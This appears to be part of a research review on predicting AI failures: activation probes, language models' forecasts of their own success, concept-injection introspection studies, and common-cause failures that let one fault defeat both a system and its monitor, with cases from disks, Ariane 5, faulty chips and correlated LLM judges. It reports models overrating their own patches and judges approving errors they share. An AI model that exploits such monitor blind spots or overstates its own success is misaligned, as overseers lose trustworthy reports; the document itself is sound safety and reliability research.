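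The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On two sets of factual questions, a model's own activations gave an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative, but they gave no advantage on mathematics. This difference makes sense if success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has memorised, while a mathematics problem is about equally hard for every model.

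However, the private signal was very weak. For one model, the figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 with its own activations and 0.50 (chance) with another model's. The test also puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because a probe learns during training that when one model is likely to succeed, the other probably is too, and this rule is wrong on every question where only one model succeeds.

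### What do activations add to the text?

For a developer, the practical comparison is between a probe and the best predictor that does not use activations. Many studies use a weaker baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with a predictor based on the words in the question. On one mathematics test, the probe scored 0.84 and the word-based predictor 0.64, but on some programming tests their scores were close. Word counts capture little of a mathematics problem's structure, so a stronger text-based predictor might have narrowed the gap.

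A question's wording predicts a model's success better in some subjects than in others. In *HARISSA* (2026), a small language model trained to predict success from the question alone reached an AUROC of 0.74 on varied reasoning puzzles, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. Success on the medical questions depended more on whether the answering model knew a particular fact, which the wording does not show. Activations should therefore be most useful for factual questions, as Ashuach and colleagues also found.

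A model's activations may add little to what can be predicted from the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that adding activations to the strongest prompt-based predictor improved its accuracy by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise of the test. The paper argues that correctness may be hard to find in the activations because it also depends on the world, so the model need not represent it. The model's decision to refuse a question or invent an answer, by contrast, must be somewhere in its activations.

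Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a stricter test in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They measured how much activations improved a predictor that already combined everything they could obtain without activations, including the prompt, the full answer, its token probabilities, and how well repeated answers agreed. In one task, two models had to recall the standard codes for hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and any code that did not exist counted as an error. The other task used multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

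| Task and model | AUROC without activations | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recalling codes, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Activations looked most impressive in the first task, but they added almost nothing there. The combined predictor was already close to perfect, partly because the same invented codes could appear in both training and test data. With Qwen2.5-7B, the codes alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The task therefore provides little evidence about errors that are new to the monitor.

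The multiple-choice gains are more meaningful, but they depend on how much outside information the comparison includes. Llama-3.1-8B usually explained its choice. When the combined predictor had the chosen option but not the explanation, activations seemed to add 0.060. Adding the explanation reduced the gain to 0.039.

As with robots, a probe may still use less compute than repeated sampling. A developer who can't have the model answer several times could therefore gain more from activations than the table suggests.

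### Correct, or only believed?

A probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect answers the model would endorse. The two usually coincide, so an ordinary test cannot show which one the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, focused on cases where they differ.

Four models answered questions about mathematics and film actors several times each. Lu kept the questions that had produced both a right and a wrong answer, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. One model answered that 14 × 14 is 197, then endorsed this wrong answer with a probability of 86%. In other cases, the model rejected right answers. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before asking the model about its belief.

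Lu built two probes, each by subtracting the average activations of one group of answers from those of another. The difference defines a direction, and a new answer scores higher the further its activations lie along it. The first probe's direction ran from wrong to right answers, and the second's from rejected to endorsed answers. Lu fitted both probes on mathematics and tested them on films, then did the reverse.

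On the conflicting cases, the direction for endorsement identified endorsed answers with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93, while the direction for correctness identified right answers with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, worse than chance. The model had rejected every right answer in these cases, so a probe that followed the model's belief would rank wrong answers above right ones.

A more conventional probe, which Lu built using only the labels "right" and "wrong" and no information about what the model believed, had the same problem. In all eight tests on a new subject, it tended to score the wrong answers the model endorsed above the right ones it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87. It could still appear to detect errors well on ordinary answers, where belief and correctness mostly agree.

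The result resembles that of Yax and colleagues, who used forecasts instead of finished answers. In both studies, the signal that carried over to new subjects matched what the model was leaning toward more closely than it matched the truth. A developer who tests a probe only on familiar subjects could therefore overestimate how well it will catch confident mistakes on new ones.

Lu selected conflicting cases, so the study does not show how common they are in normal use. Lu also tested only simple directions, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. A more flexible probe, or one trained on the new subject, might separate correctness from belief better.

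## Can a model simply be asked whether it will fail?

A developer needs access to a model's activations and a record of its past mistakes to build a probe. Asking the model for its chance of success requires neither, so this method can also be used on a closed model that a company rents. Models readily give a number, but in tests so far it has usually been too high, and it has often been only slightly better than chance at distinguishing future successes from failures.

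### Forecasts before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked GPT, Claude and Llama models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still tended to give higher forecasts for the tasks they could solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for this test because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

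Newer models are also overconfident when they work as agents, using tools such as a file editor to carry out a task over many steps. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, and its forecasts averaged 13 percentage points above its success rate. For two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, the gaps were 22 and 38 points. All the models lowered their forecasts on a harder set of tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

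Overconfidence does the most damage when failure is costly. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine work contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. If p is the probability of success, the expected profit from accepting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being offered one it could solve. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. A model that put its chance of solving a given task at 80% would expect to earn 60 cents by accepting that contract. A perfect forecaster would accept only the tasks it could solve and average 50 cents per offer.

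The models had access to the results of their earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline more contracts, accepting only about half by the fifth, and its profit grew. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet 3.5 had in effect raised its threshold for accepting a task without getting better at ranking tasks. Raising the threshold is enough to make money if the ranking is better than chance. For example, if a model that earned nothing by accepting every task now accepts only the half it rates highest, and 65% of those succeed, it earns 30 cents per accepted contract with the same forecasts.

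All of the models remained overconfident, and after nine contracts they still predicted success more than half of the time. Their decisions were close to rational given those predictions, so the poor results came mainly from the forecasts rather than how the models used them. The forecasts also seem to be meaningful, since they predicted what the models went on to do.

### Do forecasts improve as the work proceeds?

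In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent forecasts better once it has seen the problem up close. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that typically require changes to several files. For each model, a second agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before, during and after the work. The second agent could read the files but not run any code.

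The table gives the average forecast at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the steps done | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% done | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% done | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

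Average confidence fell over time, but it fell about as far in the runs that would succeed as in those that would fail, so the decline doesn't show growing realism. Claude's forecasts dropped slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on the others (38 points). Stopping a run because confidence had fallen would have been about as likely to end a successful run as a failing one. Gemini's ranking improved after the first quarter, although its forecasts remained far too high.

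The agents became confident again when they reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In one task, the first agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The agent that made the forecast beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, a technical setting whose exact name it could not look up. The agent that reviewed the finished patch found the logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

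Forecasts made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than the reviews did, with AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as riskier than another. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviews did worse because a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. The reviewers also had to judge the patches without running them, as a programmer normally would.

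The forecasts in this experiment came from an agent that shared the first agent's model but not its activations, so they resemble an outside judge's assessments more than self-reports. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself for a new forecast after each tool use, running ten models on 499 tasks from an earlier collection, SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The final forecasts ranked the tasks significantly better than the first ones for only four of the ten models. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

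Confidence therefore rose during the work in one experiment and fell in the other, even for models from the same family. The tasks and models differed, but the wording of the instructions may also matter. Kaddour and colleagues told their observers to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered the forecasts whether or not the work was going badly.

### Asking for bugs instead

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents look for bugs in each finished patch before giving a forecast. Another patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

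The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per task. But when a model succeeds on only a third of its tasks, anything that lowers its forecasts will improve calibration. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 or 12 points on good and bad patches alike, so the instruction added no information. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that converts stated probabilities into the matching success rates, reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01 without any bug hunt. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Their reviews probably found some real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

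Consulting several models helped little. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than another model's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about their own patches and about another model's, so favouring their own work does not alone explain the problem.

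### Where does the number come from?

A model can predict whether it will fail without any access to its internal state. It may base its prediction on how easy the task looks, or repeat what its training data contained about the abilities of similar models.

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, suggests that models' picture of themselves comes more from text about older models than from their own performance. The study asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of overall ability. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic's smallest tier, gave similar estimates, and recent models tended to underestimate themselves. The models barely changed their estimates when they could use the web and write code to test their abilities. Most of the changes they did make came from working out when their training data ended and assuming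 they were a model released after that date.

These are quick experiments, and they don't contradict the results on overconfidence. A model can underrate its general ability and still overrate its chance of fixing a particular bug. The experiments also don't show whether the newest models forecast individual tasks better than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested.

### Planting a thought

To test whether a model's report can depend on its internal state, researchers need to know what that state contains. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey solved this problem by putting something there. The method, concept injection, works as follows:

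1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The remaining pattern represents the concept of dust.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the pattern to the activations of one layer while the model processes the question and answers it. On the others, add nothing.
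4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it has mentioned the word, identifies the concept correctly and writes coherently.

The timing requirement matters because the injected pattern also pushes the model to talk about dust. A model that had already written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own text that something had been injected.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the pattern was injected at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, neither it nor the other Claude models in commercial use reported an injection in any of 100 trials. Lindsey also tested whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to answer "yes", and found that they did not on unrelated questions where the right answer was "no".

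The model failed the test in most trials. It did not detect weak patterns, and strong ones took over its answers or garbled them. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied any injection and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model also needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers showed signs of introspection.

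Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to error detection. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he first injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its judgement therefore depended partly on whether the output matched its earlier activations.

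A check of that kind could catch a slip, in which the output departs from what the model was about to produce, but probably not a confident mistake. If a model has wrongly learned that a battle took place in 1815, its activations and its answer will agree.

### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that establishing introspection in a strong sense requires showing both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the model's report depends on something in its internal state that nobody could recover from the input. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own states, for instance that its answer was a guess. It isn't enough for those states to influence what it writes.

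Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a limit. It could detect injections very reliably and would have privileged access, but nothing in it would represent the state as altered. A reliable report therefore cannot establish second-order computation by itself. Singh and colleagues want experiments in which second-order computation and a simpler mechanism would produce different reports, and evidence of how the model produces its reports.

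Some earlier experiments do not even establish privileged access. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before any layer of the network had processed them, and the classifiers predicted one version of the labels as well as the models did. For another version, they scrambled the data so that the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

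Concept injection meets the privileged access criterion because the injected pattern appears nowhere in the text. But it is unclear what the model detects. Every trial in Lindsey's main test was either normal or injected, so a model that could tell only that something was odd would score as well as one that could tell that someone had altered its activations.

Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". They began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This may put the model in an unusual state, but the researchers don't directly alter its activations.

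Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed the original test. They often detected injections and rarely raised false alarms on normal trials, and the Llama model did considerably better than Claude had. But both also often reported an injection on the gaslight trials. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the Llama model performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while the Qwen model mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the original test and failed the extended one.

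If the models are detecting irregularity in general, their reports are a form of anomaly detection and may not predict failure, since an unusual state can still produce a correct answer. The experiment does not rule out introspection, and Singh and colleagues do not claim that it does. They note that a system could monitor its own state without knowing what caused it, and that training could probably teach a model to distinguish the two kinds of interference. They also could not test the Claude models from the original study, because only Anthropic can inject patterns into them.

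### Replies and a year of mixed results

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) provide a partial reply in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance, and removed the concept before asking about the injection. The model therefore could not be reacting to an ongoing disturbance or inferring the injection from odd things it had written. It could detect the injection only from what remained in its stored record of the earlier text.

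The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to answering "yes".

| Prompt | Concept injected | Nothing injected |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Question with a document on how models could introspect | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The document raised detection by almost 40 points and false alarms by only 0.6. The model's middle and later layers also contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best prompt, this information identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the answers.

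The signal was strongest a few layers before the final one and then faded, so the model's answers conveyed less information than it held internally. Training may be one cause. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a finding from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that removing the activation pattern associated with refusals raised detection in another model from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

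Other results make the effect harder to interpret. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, asked after a passage of meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection instead lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Injection also changed the Qwen model's answers to some factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. Some of its apparent detections may therefore reflect a general loss of certainty.

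Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that they have not established second-order monitoring, and they did not test whether the model could tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. Their experiment shows that a model's answer can depend on an earlier internal state, which Singh and colleagues did not deny. The two groups disagree mostly about whether this should be called introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, say that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition, but they did not meet this one.

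In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of work on concept injection and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. One factor he examined is that models may deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AIs. The best candidates for real introspection are closed models, so he argues that it is up to the companies' own researchers to show that those models are different.

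### What failure prediction needs from introspection

Even a perfect score on concept injection would be weak evidence that a model can foresee its errors, so a developer would have to test error forecasts directly. An injected concept may stand out because it has no connection to the conversation, whereas most wrong answers come from the same processing as right ones. Training can also improve detection without improving related skills much. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injected patterns with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, reached 100% with a small model, but found that the skill carried over only weakly to other tasks, such as controlling a concept in the model's own activations.

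A forecast can be useful even if the model has no access to its own state, as long as the predicted probabilities match the outcomes. The drone's predictor used only camera images, and a language model could similarly base its forecast on how the task looks. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of its tasks in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. A corrected forecast of 35% for every task would have been calibrated, and it would have been enough to justify turning down a contract that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, because the expected loss is 30 cents. The same forecast would justify accepting the contract if success paid more than about $1.86.

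If a model makes the same forecast for every task, its forecasts cannot show which tasks to hand to a person. Correcting the forecast probabilities does not improve how they rank the tasks. The agents' forecasts had AUROCs mostly between 0.5 and 0.65, so they would be a weak basis for choosing which patches to review.

Access to a model's internal states could help with the ranking when the cause of an error is hidden from outside, such as a gap in what the model has memorised or damage to the model itself. A trained probe might detect the signal even if the model's answers did not reflect it, and a model that had the information would still have to report it honestly. The comparison proposed by Song and colleagues also matters in practice, because a developer has little reason to ask the model if an outside predictor is just as reliable and uses less compute.

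## What if the fault that causes the failure also silences the warning?

A single fault can make a system fail and also stop its monitor from noticing, if the two have something in common. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two components that should back each other up. Self-monitors are especially vulnerable, but external monitors can have the same problem.

A self-monitor may receive the same camera images as the system, so a dirty lens misleads both. It may also run on the same chip, so a hardware fault can affect both. A probe reads the network's own representation of the scene, so if the network processes a white lorry as open sky, the probe receives the activations for open sky. Similarly, a language model that consistently gives the same wrong answer may also predict that it will succeed.

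Which failures a self-monitor misses matters more than how many it misses. Suppose a system has 900 minor failures and 100 severe ones. A monitor that misses 18 minor failures and 82 severe ones has a 10% miss rate, the same as a monitor that misses 90 minor failures and 10 severe ones.

In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, heavy image noise increased the network's errors and reduced the share that the activation-based monitor caught.

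### The arithmetic of two monitors

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general,

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09r

where p is the miss rate of each monitor and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors always miss the same failures.

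| Correlation r | Failures that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor catches less than half of what the first one misses.

The same formula gives the chance that two copies of a component fail together. A small correlation matters most when each copy is very reliable. If each fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. With a correlation of 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000.

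### Disks that failed without warning

Hard disks have long monitored themselves through SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology), a standard that grew partly out of IBM's predictive failure analysis. A SMART drive counts events such as the replacement of a damaged area with a spare one. In *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso (2007) compared these counts with repair records for more than 100,000 drives at Google.

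Some of the signals were very informative. Drives scan their own surfaces in the background, and a drive was 39 times more likely to fail in the 60 days after its first scan error than a drive with no scan errors. But over 56% of the failed drives had shown none of the four strongest signals, so a predictor that used only those four could catch at most 44% of the failures. Over 36% had shown no signal at all, leaving aside temperature.

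This does not prove that the faults silenced the warnings. Many failures may have begun in parts of the drive that no counter covered. Some of the drives that gave no warning may not have been faulty, because Pinheiro and colleagues counted a drive as failed when technicians replaced it. They cite earlier research in which manufacturers found no defect in 15% to 60% of returned drives. The data are from 2005 and 2006, so the percentages may not hold for current drives.

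Sometimes the self-monitoring was clearly broken. A few drives reported temperatures hotter than the surface of the sun, and the researchers discarded those records. A broken sensor that kept reporting a normal temperature would have been much harder to spot.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes what happened:

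1. Both units were still running a routine that aligns them before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but engineers had kept it from Ariane 4.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. One number in the routine grew too large for the 16-bit format into which the software converted it, which holds nothing above 32,767.
3. The backup unit's computer detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same one data cycle later, a matter of 72 milliseconds.
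4. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

Both units detected the error, so the fault did not prevent the warning. But the warning was useless because the fault had left the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which would probably have affected only one unit. Both units ran the same software, so a design error that made one fail would almost certainly make the other fail too. The board noted that the shutdowns had disabled two units with healthy hardware.

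The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed the values could not grow too large. No one checked that belief against the planned flight path of Ariane 5. According to the board, a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

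### Processors that miscalculate without an error message

Most software treats any number from a processor as correct. When a processor returns a wrong number and reports no error, engineers call it silent data corruption.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes a case at Facebook (now Meta) in which files were disappearing from a database. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size and skipped the file if the answer was zero. Engineers traced the fault to one core of one processor. When it calculated 1.1⁵³ and dropped the decimals, it returned 0 instead of 156, although it correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². Neither the machine's logs nor its health monitoring showed any sign of the fault. Tests across hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of processors with silent faults. Google had a similar problem, and *Cores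 that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) puts the rate at a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

Silent faults are a particular problem in training language models, because thousands of chips may work on the same job for weeks. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 faulty graphics processors (GPUs) at ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok. In their experience, standard stress tests miss over 60% of such chips. Error-correcting memory and temperature sensors did not catch the faults. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips entered service, while 40% appeared about a year afterwards.

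Many of these faults occur only with certain inputs. ByteDance's engineers therefore take the training step that went wrong, rerun it on two groups of machines, and compare the results bit by bit. This works because the second group does not share the faulty chip.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) records 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at the same company. Most did not set off the training software's alarms, which check for impossible results such as infinity. The paper also reports that the chip maker's diagnostic tools catch about 70% of faulty chips, a higher figure than the other study gives for stress tests. The two studies describe different tests, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

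A high miss rate does not show whether the missed faults are the most harmful ones. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TrainSDC* by flipping bits in two small language models during training and tracking the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Faults in many parts of the network made the loss jump, but the effect mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that set how much the model draws on each earlier token, changed the loss only modestly at first but did the most damage by the end of training. An alarm based on sudden changes in the loss would tend to miss the most harmful of these faults.

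This is the most direct evidence that missed warnings can cluster among the failures that matter, but it is narrow. The models had only 124 million and 135 million parameters, and the researchers corrupted 100,000 values at a time. The pattern also held only for faults in the calculations that produce a model's output. Faults in the calculations that adjust its weights did similar damage almost wherever they occurred.

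Xia and colleagues propose calculating the queries and keys twice and comparing the results. Their method assumes that a fault is temporary and will not corrupt both calculations in the same way. The core at Facebook would have passed this check, because it returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ in each of three runs. All the faults that Lei and colleagues found were permanent defects in particular chips, but they caused errors only intermittently, so repeating a calculation on the same chip would catch some of these faults.

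### Can a language model tell that its weights have changed?

Quantization compresses a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This saves memory but can make the model's answers worse. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, October 2026) tested whether models could detect that they had been quantized. Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients do not recognise their own impairment.

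The researchers asked four open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits their weights used. The 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit originals. Some 4-bit versions reported quantization more often, but others did not, and the answers varied widely with the quantization method. Showing the models text they had just written did not consistently help.

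A probe, by contrast, could distinguish the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions almost perfectly from their activations just after the first quantized layer. Attempts to identify the version from its written answers were right less than 40% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

The probe's success counts against the strongest form of the argument, in which damage to a network also hides the evidence from any monitor inside it. The models' failure to report the change is weaker support for the argument than it may seem, because even the original models could not reliably report how many bits their weights used. Quantization therefore did not disable a working self-report. Detecting quantization is also different from predicting an error.

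Izawa and colleagues then trained a model to report how many bits it was quantized to. It learned to do this for the quantization methods in its training data, but failed on other methods, and even on a familiar method with a different setting. A self-monitor trained on known kinds of damage could similarly miss a new kind.

### Are external monitors independent?

The usual remedy is to build a second component separately. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately written programs on different processors to control parts of its wings. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. The remedy works best if the two programs fail independently.

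In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had already tested extensively.

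Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Programs written by separate teams still failed on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The experiment counted joint failures whether or not the wrong results matched, so comparing the two programs could still have raised an alarm if their wrong results differed.

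Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one checked whether three points were in a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot to check for 180 degrees too.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. This alone can make two monitors' misses correlated. Suppose a fifth of all failures are hard, and each monitor misses 40% of the hard ones and 2.5% of the easy ones, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss the same failure about 3.3% of the time (0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4²), instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. The correlation is 0.25, although neither monitor influences the other.

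The experiment used one fairly short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that separate versions may add less reliability than they would if they failed independently. The question is practical again because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. If the same model writes them all, the versions may repeat its mistakes.

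Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing a judge with a better model may therefore make it less independent of the system it judges.

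Agreement on wrong answers matters because a judge marks a system's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Suppose a judge would also be wrong on half the questions a system gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time. The judge would then approve 30% of the system's errors. If the answers matched only a third of the time, it would approve about 17%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

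*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. If the three models' errors are equally large on average, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%.

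These correlations describe the size and direction of forecasting errors, so they cannot be used as r in the formula for two monitors. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unforeseeable event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is approximate because the human figures come from different research.

### How to measure independence

Monitors from different suppliers or teams are not necessarily independent, so developers have to measure the independence of the two they plan to use together. They need a set of the system's failures, identified by a source that neither monitor uses. They fix both alarm thresholds, then run both monitors on every failure and count the misses.

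For example, suppose monitors A and B produce these results on 400 failures:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| A misses | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

A misses 10% of the failures and B misses 15%. Independence predicts that both would miss 1.5%, or 6 failures, but they both miss 24. B misses 60% of the failures that A misses, so adding B lowers the overall miss rate from 10% to 6%. When the two miss rates differ, the correlation is

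r = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the separate miss rates and p_AB is the share that both miss. Here r is 0.42. The 6% is the more useful figure for deciding whether the pair is safe enough, since the same correlation can go with very different numbers of missed failures.

Developers should repeat the count for severe failures alone, because the overall figure can hide a cluster of them. They should also measure a language model used as a judge separately for each model it judges. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pair of judge and judged model against known correct answers.

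Ordinary test data may contain few common-cause failures, so developers also have to create some. They can blur a camera that both monitors use, corrupt a network's activations, or run both monitors on a chip with a known defect. After the Ariane accident, the inquiry board recommended complete tests before every mission, with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*.

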